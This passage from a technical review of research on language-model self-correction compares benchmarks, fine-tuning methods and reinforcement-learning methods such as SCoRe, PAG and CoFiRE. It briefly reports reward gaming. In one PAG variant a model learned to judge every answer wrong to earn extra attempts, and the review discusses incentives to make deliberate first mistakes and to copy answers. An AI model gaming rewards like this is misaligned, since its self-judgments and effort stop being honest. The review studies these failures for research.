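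*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) also started from the model's own reasoning but inserted a longer distraction, a fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models tested reliably solved, recovery fell with size in the Qwen3 family, from 98.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 85.9% at 8 billion and 71.8% at 32 billion. The DeepSeek-R1 models built on Qwen showed no such decline, with rates of 60.6% at 1.5 billion, 73.5% at 7 billion and 69.8% at 32 billion. The model with the best mathematics scores, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered only 33.4% of the time.

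Long irrelevant insertions can expose a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests miss. But a model recovers from them by returning to the question, without having to find a mistake in a solution. If a later checkpoint recovered less often, it would mean that the model had become easier to distract, though it might still repair its own mistakes as well as before.

### Which problems leave room for revision

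The type of problem can matter as much as the type of error. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets of about 100 problems each. Some methods use only the model, some use outside tools, and some need fine-tuning. Averaged over models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 22.1 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by 6.7 on competition mathematics, 5.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on everyday knowledge. Another method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points when it had no outside tools.

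The large gain on GPQA may be partly due to unreadable first answers or a changed format, and CorrectBench doesn't separate the effects of format and content. The models averaged only 18.6% before revision, even though the standard version of the test offers four options, so guessing gives 25%. With about 100 problems per dataset, a gain of one point is about one problem per model.

CorrectBench also gives fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. Claude fixed 31.6% of wrong answers on GPQA, 36.0% on the algebra problems of AQUA and 52.1% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. It broke 7% to 8% of the right answers. These rates come from a pool of several models' responses. If they also held for Claude's own first answers, accuracy would rise by about 19 points on GPQA, where it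 starts at 32%, but by less than half a point on AQUA and on HotpotQA, where it starts above 80%.

Stav and colleagues chose their problems to find out why gains from revision vary. They tested five models on logic puzzles called SAT, a broad reasoning test called BBEH, Humanity's Last Exam and three word games. In SAT, the model has to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false, and its answer is easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors on SAT and raised accuracy on the open-ended part of BBEH by 1.4 to 11.7 points.

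They then had two other models rate each BBEH sub-task for how easily an answer can be checked and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means identical rankings. The ratings are only model judgments, but the pattern is consistent with the SAT result. A study of training should therefore keep the mix of problems constant and report each type separately, because improvement on SAT may be weak evidence of improvement on problems whose answers are hard to check.

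A flat result could also mean that nobody can improve on those problems by looking again. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, addressed this by giving people and models the same two-pass task. Non-expert crowdworkers and five language models answered, saw an earlier answer, and could then change it. On a four-option mathematics task, people improved on average from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. When guessing the rating that went with a film review, people reduced their average squared error by 18%, while every model's error rose, by 5% to 29%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the mathematics task.

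Tao and colleagues also compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch. Revision was significantly better in only one of 15 comparisons across models and tasks, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 53.0% to 54.8% on questions about the order of events.

The crowdworkers' results show that these tasks left room for improvement, but the instructions presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reviser to agree or disagree, so the comparison doesn't quite test how people and models check their own work. When a neutral request asked for changes only where the model found a specific error, the models revised much less, and revision did less harm on film reviews but still some.

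A model that checks its proposed SAT solution against the formula receives no new information, but the extra computation can be enough to expose an error. The SAT results therefore count against Tao and colleagues' conclusion that revision without outside information cannot make a model less uncertain about the answer, at least as a general rule.

### Do stronger models repair a smaller share?

Li calls the tendency of better models to fix a smaller share of their errors the "accuracy-correction paradox." On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek's chat model fixed 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%), GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168 (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29.1%). If this tendency held generally, more training might lower the fix rate.

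The paradox is not established even in these data, because they include only 30 errors from the strongest model. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's fix rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. If DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 had the same true fix rate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would still occur about a quarter of the time.

Li attributes the paradox to strong models making "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, most of which involved misreading the problem or faulty logic. This explanation is plausible, and it is the main objection to reading the paradox as a decline in ability, since the models were not repairing the same mistakes. But the evidence is weak. Each model labeled its own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek's percentages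 (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't come from all 30 of its errors, and would fit a sample as small as nine.

The results of Stav and colleagues offer a broader test. They publish fixes as shares of all problems, which convert into these fix rates:

| Model | SAT: right at first | SAT: fix rate | Open-ended BBEH: right at first | Open-ended BBEH: fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 17% | 15% |
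| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% | 100% | 81% | 9% |

On SAT, the more accurate models generally fixed a larger share of their errors, the reverse of the paradox, although Gemini's 100% is based on very few errors. On open-ended BBEH, the most accurate model by far had the lowest fix rate, as Li would predict, but among the other four the rate tended to rise with accuracy. A strong model's remaining errors are still easy to check on SAT, but may not be on BBEH.

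Tao and colleagues told each model when its answer was wrong, so the models did not have to find their own mistakes. On the mathematics task, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest first-attempt accuracy and fixed 41.3% of its errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second most accurate, fixed 37.2%. The two least accurate models, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large, fixed about 17%. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have fixed 33%, so the weaker models often repeated an answer they had just been told was wrong.

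Injecting errors lets researchers compare models on identical mistakes. On GSM8K-SC, when the error appeared in the model's own turn, Tsui found that Qwen2.5 corrected 19.0% of the errors with 7 billion parameters and 58.0% with 72 billion. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 1.9% and Llama-3.3-70B corrected 27.5%. But four Qwen3 models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, each corrected between 5% and 9% when their reasoning mode was off.

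Stronger models therefore don't consistently repair a smaller share of their errors. Where the share does fall, a likely cause is that the remaining errors are harder, though none of these studies measured error difficulty independently. All of them also compare different models, not checkpoints of one model. If the fix rate falls during a training run, the experimenter needs to test each checkpoint on the same set of errors to find out whether the model got worse at revising.

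### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim about later checkpoints | Suitable test | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| They gain more accuracy from revision in use | Own errors and own right answers on realistic problems, with a, ρ and δ reported | Δ can shrink because first answers improved |
| They are better at repairing a given mistake | The same wrong solutions at every checkpoint, preferably saved from the model's own earlier attempts | Injected errors may be unlike natural ones or resemble the training data |
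| They repair more, even allowing for problem difficulty | Own errors on problems that both checkpoints get wrong | The shared problems are few and unusually hard, and the errors on them may differ |
| They use more of an ability they already had | The same error in the user's message and in the model's own turn | The position of the text changes along with its apparent author |
| They are better at repair, apart from noticing errors | Own errors, after telling the model that its answer is wrong | With few answer options, guessing produces many fixes |
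| They are better at leaving right answers alone | Right answers mixed with wrong ones, under the same request to check | A model that never changes anything gets a perfect score |
| They are harder to distract | Irrelevant text inserted into reasoning on problems that every checkpoint solves | Recovery doesn't require finding a mistake, and results depend on the length of the insertion |

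## Fine-tuning on examples of revision

To teach revision by supervised fine-tuning, a developer needs examples that contain a problem, one or more earlier attempts, usually a request to check, and a better answer. Such examples are rare. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in popular fine-tuning datasets. In most of the datasets without reasoning-model output, the median example contained no such words. From 2022 to 2024, researchers therefore developed several ways to produce revision examples automatically. The methods differ mainly in where the mistakes and the corrections come from.

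### Where the examples come from

Many later methods borrow a training loop from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model to reason rather than to revise. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote out its working and an answer for each problem. The training program kept the working that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. Problems that the model kept failing supplied no examples, so the program showed it the right answer, had it write working that led there, and removed the hint before training. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of addition problems right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without written working.

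A developer can teach revision with this loop by having the model answer each problem twice and keeping only the cases where a wrong first answer became right. Kumar and colleagues did this for three rounds with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The method depends on the model already being able to correct some of its wrong answers. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected under 10% of its wrong answers on their test.

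Pairing avoids that dependence. If a model answers the same problem many times, some answers will be right and others wrong, and a program can place a wrong one before a right one as if the model had revised it. The idea comes from Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, who trained a separate model, the corrector. Their program chose a pair of answers, y and a better one y′, with probability proportional to

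exp(α · (v(y′) − v(y)) + β · s(y, y′))

where v scores an answer, s measures the similarity of the two texts, and α and β are weights. The similarity term favors pairs that look like an edit, so the corrector is less likely to learn to ignore the draft and start again. The corrector's own outputs then joined the pool for the next round.

With a 1.3-billion-parameter model as both generator and corrector, one correction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 8.6% to 21.3%. Accuracy reached 24.2% when the corrector saw only wrong drafts, so in normal use it must have made about a third of the correct drafts wrong. Pair-SFT, the version that Kumar and colleagues tested, trains a single model to both answer and revise, using the same kind of pairs but without adding new corrections to the pool.

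Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, built longer sequences by sampling 64 answers to each problem from a PaLM 2 model and placing up to four wrong answers before each right one. The last wrong answer was the closest to the right one by character edit distance, and the others were chosen at random. Accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the four in the training examples.

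However, about 38% of right answers became wrong at the next revision. Every earlier attempt in the training examples was wrong, so the model was never trained to leave a right answer unchanged. Snell and colleagues therefore chose the final answer from the whole sequence, by majority vote or with a verifier. With either method, a sequence of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent answers.

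In all these pairing methods, at least some of the right answers came from independent attempts, not from revising the wrong ones. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, instead had the current model make several attempts in sequence. To follow each attempt, they collected a better answer, either from a stronger model or by picking the best of 16 samples from the model itself. Their method, RISE, trains on both good and bad answers but weights each by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ controls how strongly the weights favor good answers. It subtracts each problem's average reward from r to keep easy problems from dominating. Each round retrains the base model on the data from all rounds so far.

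### Gains per round

RISE gives the clearest record of what successive rounds achieved. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on GSM8K. The warm-up taught the model the format of revision by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's revision sequences.

| Stage | First answer | Vote over five attempts in sequence | Vote over five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
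| After warm-up | 32.9% | 39.2% | 45.4% |
| After round 1 | 35.6% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| After round 2 | 37.3% | 55.0% | 51.0% |

The gain from five attempts in sequence grew from 0.6 points to 6.3, 15.1 and 17.7. Much of that gain came from voting, since a vote over five independent answers gained 13.7 points after round 2. Compared with that vote, revision went from 11.7 points worse to 4.0 points better, so the training improved revision, but by less than the 17.7-point gain suggests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, revision gained 3.4 points after round 1 and 4.6 after round 2, but after round 2 the independent vote was equally accurate.

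In these rounds, the stronger model supplied the better answers. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its own best samples for one round raised its first-answer accuracy from 45.3% to 65.6%, but the gain from revising over five attempts only rose from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Voting among independent answers reached 80.7%, compared with 73.8% for revision. Qu and colleagues expected that training without a teacher would need more rounds, which they didn't have the resources to run.

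The skill also depended on the revision procedure. In RISE, Qu and colleagues asked the model to revise by telling it that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not it was. When they used the prompts from *Self-Refine* instead, the round-2 model's accuracy fell from 37.3% to 33.3% over three attempts.

Another round of training can also do harm. Snell and colleagues had their finished revision model produce new sequences of up to five attempts, stopping each at the first right answer, and fine-tuned the base model on the successful sequences. The resulting model became substantially less accurate with additional revisions. They suspected that the new data strengthened accidental patterns unrelated to finding mistakes.

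### Old mistakes and new ones

Kumar and colleagues compared STaR and Pair-SFT on 500 MATH problems, with and without extra examples in which both answers were right. The extra examples were meant to teach the model to leave right answers alone. Converted into fix and break rates, the results are:

| Training examples | Right at first | Fix rate (ρ) | Break rate (δ) | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
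| None (base model) | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | −11.2 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 12.1% | 35.4% | −14.2 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 5.6% | 4.1% | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 11.3% | 6.9% | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The best variants gained 0.4 and 1.8 points, or two and nine problems out of 500, and neither gain is statistically distinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the improvement over the base model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Right-to-right examples repaired the damage that STaR did, but they also halved the rate at which it corrected wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, they eliminated all changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

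The fine-tuned models' edits were also small. Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between the two answers relative to their combined length. The base model sometimes rewrote much of its answer, while the fine-tuned models often changed nothing. This is behavior collapse, in which a model learns to give its best first answer and then change little or nothing.

Their most important result for training compute comes from testing the model at successive points during Pair-SFT. They had it revise a fixed set of first answers from the original model, and also its own new first answers. As training continued, its accuracy at correcting the fixed answers rose, clearly on the training problems and slightly on held-out ones, but its accuracy at correcting its own new answers fell substantially.

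Kumar and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes a model was trained to correct and those it makes after training. Fine-tuning changes how the model answers, and therefore its mistakes, but the examples still contain the old ones. Pair-SFT left first-attempt accuracy almost unchanged, so it seems unlikely that the main cause was the model solving the easy problems at the first attempt and being left with harder mistakes.

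An experiment with code supports the same conclusion. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the model revised its own programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Δ fell from +3.0 points to −1.8. This is weaker evidence than the MATH result, because the −1.8 comes from only seven programs fixed and ten broken. The repair test, unlike HumanEval, also used problems from the same collection as the training data.

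Snell and colleagues' result at first seems to contradict the finding about longer training. Their model's loss on held-out revision examples, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the right answers, began to rise during fine-tuning. This is normally a sign to stop, but checkpoints from well after that point were much better at revising. Snell and colleagues also blamed the mismatch between old examples and the model's current answers.

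In both studies, results on old examples were misleading. They improved in one study while the model was getting worse at revising its new answers, and suggested overfitting in the other while it was getting better. To decide when to stop training, a developer needs to test how well each checkpoint revises answers it has just written.

On-policy data, meaning new examples collected from the current model, directly addresses distribution shift. Qu and colleagues found that a model learned more from repairs to its own attempts than from a stronger model's data alone. But Kumar and colleagues concluded that on-policy data can correct distribution shift without preventing behavior collapse. After three rounds of STaR, they still got a Δ of −14.2 without right-to-right examples and +0.4 with them.

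### More reflection in the examples

Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning that often reach an answer, check it and reach the same answer again. Developers fine-tune smaller models on this text, which could teach them to revise without examples that pair wrong answers with corrections. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reflection in the examples makes a model better at correcting itself.

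The researchers took mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B and had another model mark every point where the working reached a candidate answer. They kept only solutions that ended with the right answer and stated it more than six times. They then made six versions of the dataset, cutting the working at the first candidate answer in one version, at the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They count these as one to six reflections. The model that wrote each solution then finished the cut response, so no example ended abruptly.

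Each dataset contained 28 million tokens, so one pass through any of them takes the same training compute by the formula 6 · P · D. Examples with more reflection are longer, so the six-reflection dataset covered 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 in the one-reflection dataset.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version and tested them on five sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Training with six reflections instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first candidate answers and 0.3 from later changes. The models also wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, which took much more inference compute for those 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples show several ways to solve a problem, which improves the first attempt.

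This way of dividing the gain could hide some self-correction, because when a model corrects a mistake before giving its first answer, the correction counts toward first-answer accuracy. But the amount of text before the first answer stayed about the same across the six datasets, so there is no sign that the models did more checking there.

A more serious objection is that these examples mostly show a model confirming a right answer, which is a poor way to teach it to correct a wrong one. Kang and colleagues addressed this in another experiment, using two Qwen3-8B solutions to each of about 6,000 problems. In one solution, the model changed a wrong candidate answer to a right one, and in the other, every candidate was right. They made five datasets in which the share of problems with the corrective solution ranged from 0% to 100%.

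The share of corrective examples made no clear difference. With no corrective examples, Llama followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one 5.0% of the time, compared with 5.3% with only corrective examples. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. These rates are per candidate answer, so they aren't directly comparable with fix rates for whole problems. Final accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points across the five datasets for either model.

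These results show that adding corrective examples doesn't necessarily teach correction, but they don't rule out teaching it through fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B made the mistakes in the examples, so the flat result could also come from distribution shift between its mistakes and those of the models being trained. A stronger test would build the corrective examples from each model's own wrong answers and update them during training.

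### Why injected errors gave opposite results

The results of two fine-tuning studies seem to conflict on whether a modest set of correction examples is enough. In the error-injection experiments of Wu and colleagues, 80% of the training solutions were entirely correct and 20% contained one to four injected errors with their corrections. Training rewarded the model only for recognizing and repairing the wrong steps, not for producing them.

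Fine-tuning on examples of revision raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication by less than 5 points compared with training on correct solutions alone. On small sudoku puzzles, two of the three models gained about 10 points and the third gained nothing. The earlier comparison showed that the models recognized injected errors far more often than their own.

On multiplication, Qwen2.5 also failed to correct many of the errors it recognized. It flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of injected ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the wrong step.

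Tsui reports success with far less effort. He fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with two passes over 5,306 examples of reasoning-model output, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The blind spot, the relative loss in accuracy when an error is in the model's own turn rather than the user's message, fell by 76.0% on average. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of checking.

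Part of the 76.0% reduction comes from how Tsui calculates the blind spot. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy when the error was in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which narrowed the gap between the two conditions. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen from 97.1% to 44.3% instead of 34.7%. Accuracy when the error was in the model's own turn still improved by a large amount.

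Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of test errors. Both kinds of training worked on injected errors. Wu and colleagues' disappointing results come from natural errors, and Tsui did not test the fine-tuned model on its own errors. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B repaired only 9.9% of its natural mathematics errors, even when they were in the user's message. Kang and colleagues also started with Llama-3.1-8B, and trained it on reasoning-model output. Their model replaced a wrong candidate answer with a right one only 5% to 6% of the time. Their problems were much harder than those in GSM8K-SC, however, so the source of the errors does not explain all of the difference from Tsui's 36.3%.

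The difference in training data counts in favor of Tsui's result. Wu and colleagues used the same program to make the errors for training and for the injected-error test, and taught the models a fixed phrase for acknowledging them. Tsui's examples came from a source unrelated to the test errors, so his model had to apply what it had learned to unfamiliar mistakes. His model was also five to eight times larger than theirs. Tsui's model might therefore do better than theirs on its own errors, but the published tests don't show whether it does.

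Neither study measured how often the trained model introduces errors into correct work. Tsui's benchmark has no error-free items, and Wu and colleagues did not penalize unnecessary corrections if the resulting step was right.

Tsui's results also give a rough idea of the effect of more data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B comes from the same family as Tsui's model and trained on about 600,000 reasoning examples, over 100 times as many. Its blind spot averages 21% over the three datasets, almost the same as the 22% for Tsui's model, but when the error is in its own turn, it reaches the right answer in 52% of cases on average, compared with 40%. The training recipes differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A few thousand examples may be enough to make a model check its work, while correcting the errors takes much more training.

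## Reinforcement learning over several attempts

RL trains a model on mistakes it has just made, so it avoids the distribution shift of fine-tuning on old examples, but it may still lead to behavior collapse. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer each training problem twice and rewarded only the second answer, expecting the accuracy gap between the two attempts to widen. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap didn't grow, and the model soon left many more of its answers unchanged.

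### Why rewarding the final answer can fail

Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 training problems on the first attempt and corrects the other 40 on the second. Another solves all 100 on the first attempt and then copies its answers. Both earn the maximum reward if only the final answer counts, but the copying model earns more if both attempts count. On new problems, both models' first answers will be worse, and only the model that learned to correct mistakes can recover.

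This argument shows that RL doesn't favor repair over copying, but not that it must end in copying. In practice, though, two things favor copying. Training improves first answers anyway, which leaves the model fewer wrong answers to practice repairing. And once the model seldom changes an answer, few of its samples contain a successful correction for RL to reinforce. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a problem in meta-learning, where a model memorizes the training tasks and ignores the information that should help it adapt to new ones.

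### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe uses two stages of RL to make copying less attractive. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two attempts, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stage I maximizes the average of

r₂ − β₂ · KL₁

where KL₁ measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from the base model's. This penalty keeps the first attempts nearly fixed, so the model can earn more reward only by writing better second answers. In the MATH experiment β₂ was 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty that applied throughout training. Stage I postpones any improvement in first answers in order to produce a model that treats the two attempts differently.

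Stage II then trains both attempts, with a bonus for improvement. Leaving out the ordinary KL penalty, the total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these rewards:

| First answer → second answer | Total reward | Total with α = 10 | Credit to first attempt | Credit to second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → right | 1 + α | 11 | 0 | 11 |
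| Right → wrong | 1 − α | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SCoRe updated each attempt using only its immediate reward, so a wrong first answer got no credit for the correction that followed, as the last two columns show. The model therefore had no incentive to make mistakes on purpose, even though the total reward was far higher for a corrected mistake than for two right answers.

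The same detail changes what the bonus does, because r₁ is fixed by the time the model writes its second answer. If the first answer was right, a right second answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10, a difference of 11. The difference is also 11 if the first answer was wrong. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. It probably works by keeping the first attempt's reward and the KL penalty from outweighing the second attempt's reward, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress.

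They tested each part of the method on 500 MATH problems:

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of RL in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| RL on a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The clearest result is the contrast with single-attempt RL, where the model gave the best first answers but made them worse when it revised them. The evidence for the separate parts of SCoRe is weaker. Removing Stage I or the bonus lowered Δ by about 2 points, but the standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points if the models changed similar shares of their answers. A user could also take the first answer from single-attempt RL and stop there. SCoRe's second answers scored 2.6 points higher than those first answers,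 but SCoRe has to generate two answers instead of one.

On MATH, SCoRe mainly reduced breaks, but on code it also improved repair. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on a different set of Python problems and tested it on HumanEval. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, a Δ of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the base model. The trained model fixed 25 of 78 wrong programs (32%) and broke 5 right ones. The base model fixed 13 of 76 (17%) and broke 8. First answers on HumanEval didn't improve, and the base model got 53.7% right, two problems more than the trained one.

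### Revising only after finding a mistake

A model trained with SCoRe always writes a second answer, even when the first is right. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model to answer, judge its answer, and revise only if it judges the answer wrong. Training rewards each right answer and each accurate judgment, checked against an answer key that the model doesn't have when it is in use. S²R, another method from 2025, also trains one model to verify and correct its own work. Jiang and colleagues note that S²R needs extensive supervised fine-tuning first, whereas PAG starts RL directly from an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

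The model's judgment of its answer has to determine whether it revises. When Jiang and colleagues kept the judgment step but made the model attempt a revision every time, it quickly stopped changing its answers. Another variant also credited the judgment step with rewards from later attempts. The model then learned to call every answer wrong, because doing so always gave it another attempt and another chance of reward. PAG avoids this by crediting each step only with its own reward, as SCoRe does.

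The official code for SCoRe isn't public, so Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version and compared it with PAG and with plain two-attempt RL. Each cell gives accuracy before and after revision:

| Model and test | Plain two-attempt RL | SCoRe | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 62.1% → 64.0% | 61.9% → 63.9% | 62.2% → 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 33.3% → 35.4% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% |
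| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four mathematics tests | 35.8% → 36.9% | 34.8% → 37.4% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

Plain two-attempt RL still gained between 1 and 2 points from revision, so it collapsed only partly. SCoRe's final answers were no better than those of plain RL on two of the three models. This makes the two-stage procedure look less essential, but it doesn't refute the original result, since the models differ and the reimplementation may not match the original code. Ranking methods by Δ can also mislead. On Llama, SCoRe's gain from revision was twice PAG's, but PAG was more accurate both before and after revision.

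PAG greatly improved the model's judgment of its own answers. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 91.2% of its right answers on MATH and flagged 65.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 52.9% and 4.4% for the base model. With 62.2% of first answers right, the trained model would flag wrong answers to about 25% of all problems, but revision raised accuracy by only 3.0 points. It therefore fixed at most about a third of the wrong answers it flagged, a figure that assumes it broke every right answer it flagged by mistake. The main obstacle for this model was now fixing mistakes rather than noticing them.

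### Does learning to revise weaken first answers?

In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) objected that a model has less to gain from avoiding mistakes if it can repair them. They had trained models to answer questions about videos. Such a model answers from a sample of frames, then may retrieve more frames and confirm or change its answer.

The argument follows from first-attempt accuracy and the fix and break rates. Final accuracy is

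a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

One more point of first-answer accuracy therefore adds only 1 − ρ − δ points to final accuracy. The SCoRe model's rates give a factor of 0.83 on MATH and 0.62 on HumanEval. If revision repaired every wrong answer and kept every correct one, the factor would be zero, and a reward for the final answer would give the model no incentive to get the first answer right.

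A bonus for improvement strengthens the effect. If SCoRe had credited its total reward to both attempts, the value of one more right first answer would have been 2 − (1 + α)(ρ + δ). With α at 10, this is negative when ρ + δ exceeds 18%. For the base model on MATH, ρ + δ is 40%, so training would initially have pushed the model toward wrong first answers.

SCoRe avoids this by crediting the first attempt only with its own reward. Lin and colleagues accept that separate credit removes the discount, but argue that first answers can still get worse because both steps use the same weights, so an update that improves revision can also change the first answer.

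They compared two ways of training from the same fine-tuned model. The baseline, outcome RL, rewarded the whole response for a right final answer and added a bonus for a repair, so it isn't a test of SCoRe's reward. Their own method, CoFiRE, protects the first answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the second look on three video benchmarks:

| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
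|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 60.4% → 60.1% | 65.9% → 65.5% | 58.3% → 57.6% |
| Outcome RL | 60.3% → 60.8% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 57.9% → 61.2% |
| CoFiRE | 64.2% → 64.5% | 69.9% → 71.2% | 62.3% → 65.2% |

Lin and colleagues call the baseline's problem "confidence erosion," but its first answers mostly stayed at the same level, and the largest drop was 0.4 points. Still, failing to improve first answers over 1,000 steps of RL is a real drawback, and CoFiRE's results show that improvement was possible.

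CoFiRE changes three things:

- It rewards the first answer for its own correctness, and raises the weight of this reward if first-answer accuracy falls more than 10 points below that of a reference model. The second look earns 1 for a fix, −1.5 for a break and −0.2 for replacing one wrong answer with another.
- It adds a supervised loss that reinforces the right answer on questions the reference model had already answered correctly, together with a KL penalty at the point where the model chooses its answer.
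- It compares the weight updates for answering and revising, and removes the part of the revision update that would undo progress on first answers.

Giving the first answer separate credit is the most direct test of the derivation. By itself, this change raised first-answer accuracy on Video-MME by 0.7 points, out of a total improvement of 3.9. The supervised loss added 1.3 points and the adjustment to the updates added 1.2. The incentive problem therefore seems to explain only a small part of the stall. Some of the remaining improvement may come from extra training on labeled answers. Each configuration was run only once, so differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

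The result may also carry over poorly to intrinsic self-correction, because the video model can obtain new evidence. Under either kind of training, it corrected about 26% of its wrong first answers when it retrieved new frames, compared with 6.2% when it only reexamined the frames it already had, though the two rates come from different questions.

Results from text models suggest that training a model to revise may slightly lower the accuracy of its first answers. SCoRe's first-answer accuracy on MATH was 1.8 points lower than that of single-attempt RL. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it was 0.2 to 1.3 points lower than that of plain two-attempt RL. But PAG had the best average first-answer accuracy for all three models, so training a model to revise doesn't have to make its first answers worse.

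Penalizing harmful revisions more heavily isn't a substitute for protecting first answers. When Lin and colleagues raised that penalty from 1.5 to 2.0, the model retrieved new frames a third less often and its final accuracy fell.

### Learning when to try again

These methods teach revision through RL, but they don't explain why imitation works less well. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) offers a possible explanation. It divides a reasoning model's behavior into sampling (writing a solution) and deciding (choosing whether to stop or try again). The same weights produce both. The hypothesis is that RL teaches a model to revise mainly by improving its decisions.

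In methods such as GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a successful response reinforces the decision to try again along with the solution that followed. The KL penalty, however, adds up over tokens, so a 300-token solution has 300 penalty terms, while the decision to try again has about one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty restrains how the model writes solutions but leaves its decisions relatively free to change. They treat supervised fine-tuning as similar to a KL penalty with no reward to balance it, so the model learns to write text that looks like reflection without learning when to act on it.

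They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers. One copy imitated solutions that included mistakes and retries, and another learned through RL. Both then multiplied three-digit numbers by numbers of three to nine digits, with 100 problems at each length:

| Digits in the second number | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with retries | 96% | 92% | 94% | 49% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
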